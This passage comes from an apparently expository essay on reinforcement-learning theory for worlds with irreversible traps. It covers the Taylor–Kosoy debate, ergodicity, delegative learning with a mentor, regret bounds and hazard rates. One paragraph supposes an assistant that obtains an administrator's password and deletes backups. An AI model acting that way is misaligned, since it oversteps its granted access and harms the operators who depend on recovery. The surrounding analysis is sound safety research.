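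An initial policy that took the stakes into account would refuse to build the technology. But such a policy would have avoided the war too, without discarding anything. It would start the war only if

$$0.05 \times \text{gain if war is good} \;>\; 0.95 \times \text{loss if war is bad},$$

so the gain would have to be more than 19 times the loss. The learner in Taylor's example is dangerous because it acts on a hypothesis it thinks is probably false, as sampling algorithms do in order to learn.

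Taylor drew a similar conclusion. She expected a roughly Bayesian agent to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes by using what it knows, but she did not expect any asymptotically optimal agent to be both useful and reasonably likely to avoid them. She proposed giving up asymptotic optimality for decisions that steer a whole civilisation and keeping it for bounded problems.

Kosoy also objected to guarantees that hold only in the long run, because an agent could lose most of the attainable value early and still satisfy them. She preferred to study what happens as the agent looks further ahead, which counts early losses in full. Her programme has since changed, although she wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that its overall spirit was similar.

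Existing proofs fit Taylor's description of learning better than the learner Kosoy had in mind. Kosoy noted in 2018 that most known regret bounds have a "trial and error" form. They require a learning period many times longer than the time between resets or, in a world without resets, than the time it takes for the effects of the agent's starting state to fade. She found this unsatisfactory because an agent with a good model should be able to extrapolate without waiting through a full cycle. Until someone proves bounds for this kind of extrapolation in realistic worlds, the usual theorems don't guarantee that an agent can avoid nuclear war by reasoning about it.

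### Two meanings of "non-ergodic"

An agent that weighs the stakes can still go wrong by using the wrong average. This problem involves another meaning of "non-ergodic". In the work discussed so far, the word mostly means that some states can't be left, or more generally that the agent can't get from every state to every other. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to rewards. The paper calls a reward process non-ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment differs from the average that a single agent collects over an unlimited time.

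The first example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each step. A direct route takes ten steps but crosses a crowd, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with somebody wrecking the robot for good. A safe route takes twenty steps. The direct route is worth 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, and the safe route is worth 80. The direct route scores higher per trip, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely end up destroyed.

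| Trips | Chance that the robot still works on the direct route | Expected total on the direct route | Total on the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onward. The direct route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the robot runs, and the safe route passes that total after 112 trips. The figure of 89 points is correct for a working robot about to make one trip, but multiplying it by the number of trips is misleading because that assumes a new robot is available each time.

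If the owner can immediately replace a destroyed robot for less than about 910 points, the direct route is better, because it gains nine points a trip and the replacements use up fewer than that on average. Whether the average over many robots is the right one therefore depends on whether somebody can replace the robot, and for how many points, and nobody can replace a civilisation.

The robot's two averages differ because of a trap, but Baumann and colleagues also give an example without one. A player starts with 100 units of wealth and repeatedly bets all of it on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth over all possible games grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a player with equal numbers of heads and tails has about half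 a unit left, while the average is about 13,000 units, most of it from a few extremely lucky players.

This player can still recover by betting only a quarter of their remaining wealth each round. In a typical game, that wealth then grows by about 0.6% per round, so getting from half a unit back to 100 takes roughly 850 rounds. For someone who needs the money next week, that may be no better than being unable to recover. Standard algorithms don't reliably avoid this mistake. In an experiment described by Baumann and colleagues, agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, bet less recklessly but still ended up with less than they started with.

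Rewards can also count as ergodic in a world with a trap. Baumann and colleagues define a weaker version of the property, which compares the average over time with the average across runs only in the long run. They prove that it holds whenever the process eventually settles into a single group of states and doesn't cycle through them at fixed intervals. A robot that always takes the direct route meets this condition because it is eventually destroyed, after which it earns nothing, so both long-run averages are zero. You therefore can't tell whether an agent is safe from the fact that its rewards are "asymptotically ergodic".

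The UCRL2 bound holds with high probability for a single run, so it is not just a claim about the average over many runs. Bounds on expected regret need more care because they do average over runs. An expected regret of 1% of the best attainable reward could mean that every run loses 1%, or that one run in a hundred loses everything. The difference may not matter to a company with 10,000 replaceable robots, but it matters a great deal if each run puts the same irreplaceable thing at risk.

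### Why more capable agents may find more traps

People who hold this view expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable. An MDP includes the agent's actions, so a more capable agent faces a different MDP even if its surroundings stay the same. An assistant that can only read a database can't delete it. If it can also write to the database, it can delete the live copy, which staff can restore from a backup. If it works out how to get an administrator's password, it can delete the backups too. The read-only assistant may have run for years without an accident, but that is very little evidence about how safe an assistant that can delete the backups would be.

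Cohen and colleagues argue that designers can't simply keep an agent's useful abilities and remove the dangerous ones. A person or an autopilot would lose a huge amount of ordinary capacity if it could not reach any state of destruction. They point out that mental hospitals recognise that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. An agent that can do a great deal in the world can usually do a great deal of damage too. Incapacitation therefore does a chess program no harm but would make a general-purpose agent much less useful.

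They also observe that a human mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous. Humanity's good record could be partly due to the same thing. If people have avoided certain traps because they couldn't work out how to reach them, that doesn't protect a more capable agent. Taylor thought that technology already foreseeable in 2018 could cause human extinction. Life survived evolution and early human history without such technology, so that survival is poor evidence that humanity could recover from the harm it might do.

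Self-modification is another example. Kosoy suggested treating its dangers as traps, because an agent that damages its own goals or reasoning may no longer be able or willing to repair them. An agent that can't edit its own code doesn't face this kind of trap.

Greater capability also helps an agent predict dangers and repair damage. Cohen and colleagues accept that some safety problems, such as self-driving car crashes, may go away as AI advances. They doubt that safe exploration is one of them, because their theorem applies to any agent, however intelligent, that has to do well in every computable world. More intelligence helps only if the agent can learn about a trap without falling into it. Kosoy noted that an agent that observes its own destruction cannot use that knowledge later.

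## The case for replacing the assumption

An agent can also avoid traps by asking a mentor who knows where they are. Researchers can prove regret guarantees for agents with such a mentor, even in worlds that contain traps. Kosoy worked on this idea before she proposed her hypothesis about human history. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one of her first posts on learning from a mentor, explains that the agent needs outside knowledge, which the Heaven or Hell problem also illustrates.

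For any task that people can already do, somebody has this knowledge. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) considers two ways of giving it to an algorithm. Someone can specify it formally, or a human can be available while the agent learns. Kosoy prefers the second because human knowledge is often too complex and intuitive to formalise.

### Handing over control when hypotheses disagree

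In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which hands control to the mentor for a single step. The mentor's action affects the world as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it.

Suppose the delivery robot has two hypotheses about the side door in its corridor. Either the door leads to the staircase and the mentor never opens it, or it leads to the shortcut and the mentor opens it one time in ten. The robot starts with even odds and then repeats these steps:

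1. As in Thompson sampling, it picks a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, the robot acts. If not, it hands over control for that step.
3. It updates its beliefs on what happened, including what the mentor did.
4. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold. If it deletes the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the fixed period ends, and hands over control when there are none.

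When the robot picks the shortcut hypothesis and reaches the door, its plan is to go through. But on the staircase hypothesis the mentor would never do that, so the robot hands over control. If the mentor opens the door, that refutes the staircase hypothesis, and the robot can use the shortcut from then on. If the mentor walks past, the shortcut hypothesis becomes slightly less likely. After 44 handovers at the door without the mentor opening it, the probability of the shortcut hypothesis is below 1%. With a threshold of 1%, the robot deletes that hypothesis and stops handing over control at the door.

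The check in step 2 works because the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but if the true one is still on the list, an action that passes the check for every hypothesis passes it for the true one too.

The robot can still delete the true hypothesis by bad luck. In the shortcut world, the mentor has about a 1% chance of walking past the door 44 times in a row, and the robot would then give up the shortcut for good. If the list of hypotheses were longer, the deleted one could be the only one that predicts a particular trap. A lower threshold makes deleting the true hypothesis less likely, but the robot then needs more help before it can rule out false ones.

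### Kosoy's conditions and her bound

Kosoy calls a mentor "ε-sane" if it meets two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that loses long-run value, so it never enters a trap, and it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

Her regret bound uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. She scales regret so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the mentor is ε-sane under every hypothesis and the horizon is long enough, then whichever hypothesis is true,

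$$\text{Regret} \;<\; C \left[ N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + A\right)(\tau + 1) \right]^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here N is the number of hypotheses, A the number of actions, τ a measure of how much harm a recoverable mistake can do, and C a fixed constant. Regret goes slowly to zero as the horizon grows. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long divides the bound by ten. It also multiplies the number of handovers by about ten, except in a small fraction of runs. This is the total for the whole run, so an agent with a very long horizon acts alone almost all the time.

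The bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. If nothing else changes, increasing the number from 10 to 100 multiplies the bound by about 38, and offsetting that increase requires a horizon two million times as long. A realistic agent would need far more than 100 hypotheses to describe the world and its mentor. The horizon must also be set before the algorithm starts, because the threshold and the length of the fixed period in step 1 both depend on it.

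The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. In an example from Kosoy's early post, one action is a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1. The mentor almost never enters the trap but chooses between the other two nearly at random, so it earns about half of what is possible. The agent doesn't know which action is which. It watches the mentor for a while, then repeats the mentor's most frequent action forever, which earns it nearly the maximum. An agent that always asked would earn only as much as the mentor.

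Kosoy (2017) had already proved in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that regret shrinks at this rate, which corresponds to total regret growing as T^(3/4) over T steps. A commenter on that post suspected that the result covers only ergodic MDPs, because part of the proof discards any state the agent can't reach from the start. But this doesn't remove traps like the bottom of the stairs, which the robot can reach from the corridor but can't return from.

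### Worlds where the same state never returns

Kosoy's theorem assumes a finite number of states, so an agent that runs long enough could ask about every one. Real agents rarely see the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues (final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) allow infinitely many states. Their agent is never reset, starts with no knowledge of the environment, and never sees its rewards. It learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

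Regret here compares the agent with the mentor instead of the best possible policy. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and run separately for T steps, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. This definition avoids counting an agent in Hell as a success.

To avoid asking about every new state, the agent has to use what it learned in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which limits how badly this can go wrong. Write π^m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) for the chance that action a in state s avoids catastrophe. Then for any two states s and s′,

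$$\left|\, \mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s')) \,\right| \;\le\; L \,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

If the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor did in s′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two states. Suppose a medical system judges spots on X-rays by size alone, and L is 0.1 per millimetre. If it treats a 3.1 mm spot as the doctor treated a 3 mm one, it adds at most 0.01 to the risk. For MDPs, the same assumption also applies to the probabilities of each next state.

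The assumption fails if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues answer that the two spots are then not similar, and that a better description of the state would place them further apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or have that full description, but it does need to measure distances correctly under it. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. The requirement is demanding for agents that work through computers, because two commands can differ by one character when one deletes a test database and the other deletes the real one.

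The mentor must also be reasonably predictable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that local generalisation is not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is then nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The paper's positive results therefore assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn.

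### The three reductions

Plaut and colleagues prove their theorem by starting with an easy problem and making it harder three times. In the easy problem, a learner predicts the mentor's action at each step and then sees the right answer, and no mistake has lasting effects. If the mentor's policy comes from a simple class, existing algorithms make very few wrong predictions.

The first reduction removes most of the feedback. The learner asks on about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learns only from those. It may then make up to T/k times as many mistakes as the original algorithm would make in k steps.

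The next setting allows catastrophes. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether the mentor took that action when asked in an earlier state within distance r of the current one. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. By local generalisation, a wrong prediction now adds at most L × r to the risk of catastrophe.

The last reduction adds rewards and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues split regret into how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. The first part is the difficult one because it includes all the consequences of falling into a trap. They show that if, for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe is at most R, then its regret over T steps is at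 most (T + 1)R.

The growth rate follows from how they choose k and r. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, they set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\underbrace{T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}}_{\text{mistakes, } T/k} \times \underbrace{T^{-\frac{2}{2n+2}}}_{\text{risk per mistake, } r} \times \underbrace{T}_{\text{steps}} \;=\; T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

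The number of questions to the mentor has the same exponent as regret. This exponent is always below 1, so regret per step and the rate of asking both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first no-regret guarantee for worlds with traps and infinitely many states.

### The price of many dimensions

The exponent gets very close to 1 as n grows. This table shows how many steps it takes for average regret to fall to 0.1, with all constants ignored:

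| Numbers describing a state (n) | Total regret grows as | Average regret | Steps until it reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | T^(−1/6) | 1 million |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | T^(−1/22) | 10^22 |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | T^(−1/202) | 10^202 |

At one step per second, 10^22 steps would take about 300 trillion years, and the agent would still be consulting the mentor on about one step in ten. Ten numbers are also very few for describing the situation of a surgical robot or a software agent.

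These figures are optimistic because the full bound also multiplies regret by L and by a factor that grows with log T. Including just the logarithm raises the requirement for n = 10 from 10^22 steps to more than 10^70. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The bound is so weak because an agent that knows nothing has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, and the number of examples grows exponentially with n. Adding traps does not worsen the exponent, provided there is a mentor. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in 2012 for infinitely many states in a world where every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start would improve the bounds a good deal, since it would no longer have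 to cover the whole space by asking the mentor.

### Can a person be the mentor?

Kosoy's proof requires a mentor whose chance of entering a trap is exactly zero, but people make mistakes. If every hypothesis gave the mentor a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling through the side door, going through it would always pass the check in step 2, and the robot would do it without asking.

Her earliest version allowed only extremely rare slips. Over a horizon of t steps, the mentor's chance of taking a trap action had to shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which is about 4 in 10^44 for 1,000 steps, ignoring constants. Kosoy wrote in 2017 that even her weaker conditions were unrealistic for humans. She added that they ruled out the use she cared about most, having AI prevent catastrophes, because they required a mentor who could already avoid every catastrophe. In 2018 she planned to combine delegation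 with a limit on how far the agent may depart from the mentor's behaviour, so that the mentor's hazard rate could be low rather than zero.

Plaut and colleagues can allow an unsafe mentor only because they measure regret against whatever the mentor does. If the mentor falls down the stairs once in a million steps, an agent that falls about as often can still have low regret. Their theorem doesn't establish whether that rate is acceptable.

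A human mentor also doesn't know the true state of the world. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers mentors who act well given their beliefs. If the agent is right to treat those beliefs as well calibrated, it ends up doing about as well as anyone could with the same beliefs. Kosoy thinks this is arguably the best anyone can expect. But it also means that the agent will go through the side door if the mentor believes it is safe.

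In their 2018 debate, Taylor asked why anyone would expect the mentor to judge the agent's actions well, since whether an action is catastrophic may depend on a plan only the agent understands. Kosoy agreed this was a real problem. A person who acts sensibly alone might still be unable to take over partway through something the agent started, even if the agent had done exactly what they would have done, because they wouldn't know the agent's reasons for each step as they would remember their own.

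She proposed that the mentor keep a "diary" that records their reasoning as fully as possible. The diary would be part of the environment, and the agent would assume that writing in it has no side effects. Because the agent learns to act only in ways the mentor might, it would have to keep the diary too. A mentor who took over could then read what the agent was doing and why.

Taylor replied that this didn't cover cases where the agent changes the situation, such as when it is building a nuclear reactor and the mentor doesn't understand reactors. The agent could explain the plan in the diary first, but Taylor thought this was essentially the same as requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy was happy to call it that, but she was interested in getting transparency without adding it by a separate technique. A mentor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the agent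 wouldn't either.

This works only if the mentor also behaves sensibly in unfamiliar situations. Kosoy's theorem assumes this by requiring the mentor to be sane in every state, including states that only the agent could have brought about. Under that assumption, a sequence of safe actions is safe at any length, because each action preserves the attainable long-run value. But a real mentor is reliable only in situations they roughly understand. An agent could take ten steps that each look reasonable and reach a situation where the mentor's judgement is no longer reliable. The diary might prevent this if the explanations are honest and the mentor can follow them. Kosoy wrote that the idea deserved a formal analysis.

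Taylor also worried that such an agent could no longer make long-term predictions, because nobody can easily test them. Kosoy replied that she was giving up only on testing some of these predictions. When a test could be fatal, the agent has to rely on human judgement, which it learns from the mentor.

A more practical problem is that delegation requires a mentor who can act at any moment, which Kosoy acknowledged is unrealistic for an agent that acts many times per second. The agent could hand over control for longer periods and treat each period as a single action, but this makes the bound exponentially worse. If the mentor picks the optimal action one time in ten, it picks ten optimal actions in a row only one time in ten billion, and ε falls accordingly. She thought a better way of scheduling handovers was needed.

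A later version, "timeline-driven" delegative reinforcement learning, instead uses the human as an oracle for expected utility, according to a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Kosoy told the commenter that this avoids the problem of many human-like steps adding up to something no human would do. One objection, raised in another comment, is that the scheme still needs humans with certain good qualities, such as well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success. People are often badly calibrated about plans unlike any they have seen before.

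### Learning without a mentor

Plaut and colleagues note that a mentor may not always be available, and they leave learning without one to future work. They suggest that an agent could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterward. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, because its agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Like Kosoy's layered hypothesis, learning from bad experiences can't help with a danger when no milder harm comes first as a warning.

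Recent work that doesn't give the agent a mentor can still depend on the old assumption. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* gives a method for converting almost any algorithm with a suitable regret bound into one that learns the best policy when an opponent may choose the transition probabilities from a known set. But the method starts from algorithms for weakly communicating MDPs, so it doesn't show how to learn in a world with traps that the agent could have avoided.

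### Relying on a good prior

Taylor proposed giving up regret guarantees when making civilisation-scale decisions and building something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee of doing well in a broad class of worlds. Learning theory might still help people choose the prior, but she didn't expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with large decisions.

The Heaven or Hell problem shows why this could be attractive. Suppose the designers are 99% sure that button B leads to Heaven, and they give the agent that belief. The agent presses B, and if the designers' confidence is well calibrated, its expected regret is 1% of T, which is not a no-regret guarantee. But in ten dimensions, the bound from Plaut and colleagues' theorem is T^(21/22), ignoring constants, and that doesn't fall below 1% of T until T passes 10^44. For any realistic deployment, a good prior could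 reduce regret much more than a good rate. However, nobody can prove that the 99% is right, and Taylor accepted that specifying the right prior directly seems hard.

One of Kosoy's reasons for resisting this was computational. When there are no traps, an agent can approximate the best Bayesian policy by sampling hypotheses, as long as there are few of them and each is easy to plan for. She suspected, though she had no proof, that no feasible method can approximate that policy in general when there are traps.

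Kosoy also thought that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligence works in this world. A Bayesian agent does well on average over the worlds in its prior, but it may still do terribly in the actual one, for example because of Bayesian paranoia. Yet intelligent animals outcompete those that rely on instinct, and humans evolved in a narrow range of environments but can do many other things. Kosoy found this easier to explain if intelligence is effective in most worlds.

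Taylor answered that there is no coincidence to explain, because evolution produces many simple priors and the ones that work survive. She later partly conceded, agreeing that evolution can find a good simple prior only if one exists, and that nothing in Bayesian theory guarantees one exists for agents with limited computing power.

Kosoy was open to a compromise in which regret bounds no longer define intelligence but still guarantee that an AI system picks up human knowledge and values. Taylor had suggested that an agent's beliefs should take into account that its creators designed it to be useful to them. Kosoy replied that delegation essentially does this, since it lets people pass on what they know without writing it into the prior by hand. In Heaven or Hell, the designers could either set the agent's prior to 99% or press the button themselves while it watches. Either way, the agent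 ends up in Hell if they are wrong about B.

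## How rare irreversible events must be

In their 2018 debate, Kosoy thought traps were rare enough for learners to do well and Taylor doubted it, but neither put a number on "rare enough". The number depends on how long the agent runs, how much its operator is willing to lose, which learning algorithm it uses, and what counts as irreversible.

### Traps are a matter of degree

Strictly speaking, the world never returns to a past state. A robot that drives to the desk and back has drained its battery, worn its wheels and slightly warmed the corridor. For this reason, when Taylor raised the second law of thermodynamics, Kosoy counted lost value instead of lost states.

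She added that her approach doesn't rule out any single world, because an agent built only for that world could follow the best policy there from the start. Traps are a problem only when an agent has to do well in several possible worlds, as in Heaven or Hell.

Her basic definition of a trap applies in the limit as the agent looks further ahead. She compared this to the study of computing time, where theorists usually start with how running time grows with input size, although people ultimately care about inputs of a particular size. She said the concept of a trap becomes "fuzzy" for an agent with a fixed horizon, because an action can lose any fraction of the value.

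For example, if a technician needs a day to carry the fallen robot back upstairs, a fall on the first morning loses 0.3% of a one-year contract but half of a two-day one. A claim that a world has no traps is therefore incomplete without a time period and a threshold for what fraction of the value counts as a substantial loss.

### Adding traps to a regret bound

The following argument adds only a simple comparison to the bounds in the works named so far, but does not appear in any of them. Suppose a second corridor is identical to the one with the staircase, except that it has a lift at the bottom of the stairs. Whatever a fallen robot does there, the lift returns it to the corridor on the next step. The second corridor is communicating, so the usual bounds apply to it.

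Now run the same algorithm in both corridors with the same luck. The two runs are identical until the robot falls. Let q be the chance that it falls within T steps. If it doesn't fall, it earns the same in both corridors. If it does, the two totals differ by at most T, because each reward lies between 0 and 1. The best policy in the original corridor stays away from the stairs and would earn just as much in the second corridor, so the robot faces no higher a standard in the original. Therefore

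$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \;\le\; B(T) + qT,$$

where B(T) is any bound on expected regret in the corridor with the lift. (The UCRL2 bound holds only with probability 1 − δ, so using it adds at most δT.) The same argument works for any world that becomes communicating once its traps have exits.

D measures the hardest journey between any two states, including journeys into the trap. If the robot can reach the bottom of the stairs only by a freak accident, D is enormous even though the robot has no reason to go there. Newer bounds avoid this problem by replacing D with the "bias span", which is the largest gap in total reward between any two starting states and is never larger than D. With the lift in place, a robot that starts at the bottom of the stairs loses very little, so the span stays small. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and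 Chen, 2026) gives a practical algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate, roughly the square root of span × SAT, once T is large enough. The examples here use D, but they could use the span instead.

### How small the hazard rate has to be

Suppose the agent has the same small hazard rate h at every step. If it falls at step t, it loses at most the remaining T − t steps. Adding this up over the run gives an expected loss of about

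$$h\,[(T-1) + (T-2) + \dots + 1] \;\approx\; \frac{hT^2}{2}.$$

A reasonable meaning for "close enough" is that this loss is smaller than the regret the agent might have anyway from ordinary learning. That regret is on the scale of √(DSAT), leaving out constants and logarithms. The condition is then

$$\frac{hT^2}{2} < \sqrt{DSAT}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h < \frac{2\sqrt{DSA}}{T^{3/2}}.$$

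For a world with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, DSA is 10,000. This table shows how much risk the condition allows there:

| Steps (T) | √(DSAT) | As a share of T | Highest allowed hazard rate | Chance of falling at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10% | 2 in 10 million | 18% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 2 in 10 billion | 2% |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 0.1% | 2 in 10 trillion | 0.2% |

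A run 100 times as long needs a hazard rate 1,000 times as low, so no constant hazard rate above zero is low enough forever. At a hazard rate of one in a billion, the same world is close enough for about 34 million steps, or 13 months at one step per second. After that, the expected loss from falls exceeds the scale of ordinary regret.

The result also depends heavily on the constants. Jaksch and colleagues prove only that some world of this size forces a regret of 0.015 times √(DSAT), which is 1,500 over a million steps. For a learner that good, falls could become the main source of regret once the hazard rate passed 3 in a billion. The proven UCRL2 bound for this world is far above a million over the same million steps, so every hazard rate would pass a test based on it. A weak bound makes a dangerous world look close enough because it allows so much regret that the regret from falls fits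 within it.

### A regret bound can survive when the agent doesn't

In the first row of the table, the agent meets the condition and still has an 18% chance of falling into a trap. A fall at a random time loses half the run on average, so when a fall is unlikely, the condition allows the chance of one to be about twice the average regret. An operator who would accept 10% fewer parcels might not accept an 18% chance of losing the robot, let alone the building.

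*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a learner that starts with a budget and repeatedly chooses among several options, known as arms, whose rewards can be negative. The learner has to stop when the budget runs out. The paper defines this moment as the time of ruin, and the probability of ruin as the chance that it ever comes.

Adapting an existing algorithm by ending the regret calculation at the time of ruin is difficult because, according to the paper, the chance of ruin by a given date is usually very complicated to calculate. The paper uses the chance of ever being ruined instead. Its analysis also requires at least one arm that gives the learner some chance of surviving if it plays that arm forever, because otherwise no strategy would have any chance of surviving, even by switching between arms.

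An operator therefore needs a limit on the probability of ruin as well as a regret bound. Keeping the chance of ruin below 1% over a million steps requires a hazard rate of about 1 in 100 million per step, 20 times stricter than the condition in the table. Even a 1% chance is far too high for a trap that would kill people.

### Mistakes that take a year to undo

Regret bounds can also become useless in a world with no permanent traps. Suppose an agent makes one decision per second in a world with 20 states and five actions, and the worst possible mistake takes a year to undo. The world is communicating, but D is at least a year, or about 32 million steps, so DSA is at least 100 years.

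√(DSAT) is larger than T whenever T is less than DSA, so for the first 100 years a bound on this scale is no better than the trivial one, that an agent can't lose more than all the available reward. The bound on average regret takes 10,000 years to fall to 10%. The standard theorems therefore give the operator no reason to expect good performance in the first century. They don't prove that every algorithm would do badly in that time, since the lower bound from Jaksch and colleagues doesn't cover runs shorter than DSA.

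If the agent would otherwise have earned the maximum reward for that year, the bias span is also about a year's worth of reward, so using it doesn't help here. Besides the part that grows with √T, regret bounds contain terms that dominate early in the run. Zamir and colleagues show that the size of these terms depends on whether the algorithm knows the span in advance. With a known span, their algorithm reduces them to about span × S²A, which is 2,000 years' worth of reward in this example. They prove that without that knowledge, no algorithm can get below about span² × SA, which is 3 billion years' worth. Both figures far exceed what an agent could earn in a five-year contract, but the gap between them shows how much it helps to know how bad the worst mistake could be.

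Kosoy calls serious but reversible mistakes "quasi-traps", because they act like traps over short periods. Most known regret bounds depend on some measure of how much harm a mistake can do, such as the diameter, the bias span or the time until the starting state stops mattering. She finds this unsatisfactory because the worst possible mistake then determines the guarantee, even if a sensible agent would almost never make it.

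The comparison with the lift shows what a better guarantee might look like. Suppose the agent stops learning while it waits for rescue and then carries on from where it left off. Its expected regret is at most

$$B(T) + N R,$$

where B(T) is again the bound for a world where recovery is immediate, R is the time recovery really takes, and N is the expected number of times the agent makes the mistake. If the rest of the world has a diameter of 19, √(DSAT) is only about 0.2% of T over ten years. One year-long recovery in that decade adds 10%. The agent's regret would then be about 10% (leaving out constants as before), in a world where the standard bound is uninformative for a century.

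A quasi-trap is also easier to tolerate than a trap because the acceptable rate of falling into one doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. An operator who can accept a 10% loss can accept one such mistake every ten years for as long as the agent runs. But N depends on how the agent learns.

### The learner affects its own hazard rate

Suppose people have worked in the corridor for 100 million steps and nobody has ever fallen down the stairs. If a harmful event never occurs in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. The hazard rate for these people is then below about 3 in 100 million, which easily meets the condition in the table for a run of a million steps. But these people never opened the side door, and a robot running UCRL2 will open it because nobody has recorded what happens when someone does.

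According to *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, an optimistic algorithm keeps trying to reach unvisited states even when they are impossible to reach. The paper treats this as wasted effort, but the same behaviour is dangerous when reaching the unvisited state means falling down the stairs.

The paper's own algorithm, TUCRL, limits this waste. It stops treating an action as a possible route to new states once it has tried the action more than about √(T/SA) times. In a world with 21 states and five actions, that is 98 tries after a million steps. The rule works well for states that can't be reached, but it doesn't protect an agent from a dangerous action. If each try had a 1% chance of being fatal, an agent that made all 98 tries would have a 37% chance of surviving.

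Leike notes that algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state several times, or even infinitely often, so this behavior is not limited to optimistic algorithms.

A constant hazard rate is the wrong model for learners like these, because they run most of the risk early, while most actions are still untested. In a world with 100 state-action pairs, one of which leads to a trap, an optimistic learner may fall in within the first few thousand steps and lose nearly the whole run. If q is the probability that the learner falls into a trap, the condition becomes qT < √(DSAT). With DSA at 10,000 and T at a million, q has to be below 10%. Since the learner will try almost everything within reach, q is roughly the probability that the world contains *any* trap the learner could get into. A record of people rarely falling into traps may be almost irrelevant to that probability.

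A more careful learner can have a much lower hazard rate in the same world. Kosoy suggests that an agent should be optimistic only where it can find out the truth cheaply, and pessimistic where finding out would cost a lot. Her proposed method, the "expanding safety envelope", works as follows:

1. Each hypothesis about the world comes with a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. The list includes a best long-run action for every state.
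2. The agent chooses at random among the actions that every remaining hypothesis lists as safe.
3. What it observes rules out some hypotheses, so more actions may now be on every remaining list.
4. It repeats this with the larger set. The method succeeds if the set grows until it contains a best policy, and fails if the agent reaches a state where no action is known to be safe.

In the corridor, the robot could walk up to the side door and read the sign on it, which is safe whether the door leads to the stairs or the shortcut. If the sign is reliable, the robot then knows whether to go through. If there is no sign or other safe source of information, the set never grows to include the door.

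Kosoy argues that one can check in reasonable computing time whether the method will succeed for a given set of hypotheses and lists. Checking whether *any* method could learn safely is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects to find an efficient way to do it for large problems. She also expects that applying the method to quasi-traps would give bounds that depend on how common costly departures from the best policy's path are, not just on the worst one. So far this is a research proposal, and no theorem supports it.

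### Does the agent know when it will stop?

If the hazard rate falls as the agent learns, the agent may survive indefinitely. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, writes the probability of survival as a product over all the steps:

$$P(\text{survive}) = (1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)(1-\varepsilon_3)\cdots$$

Here ε_t is the chance that the agent enters an irreversible state at step t. According to the paper, without resets the agent inevitably enters one unless it can avoid such hazards completely.

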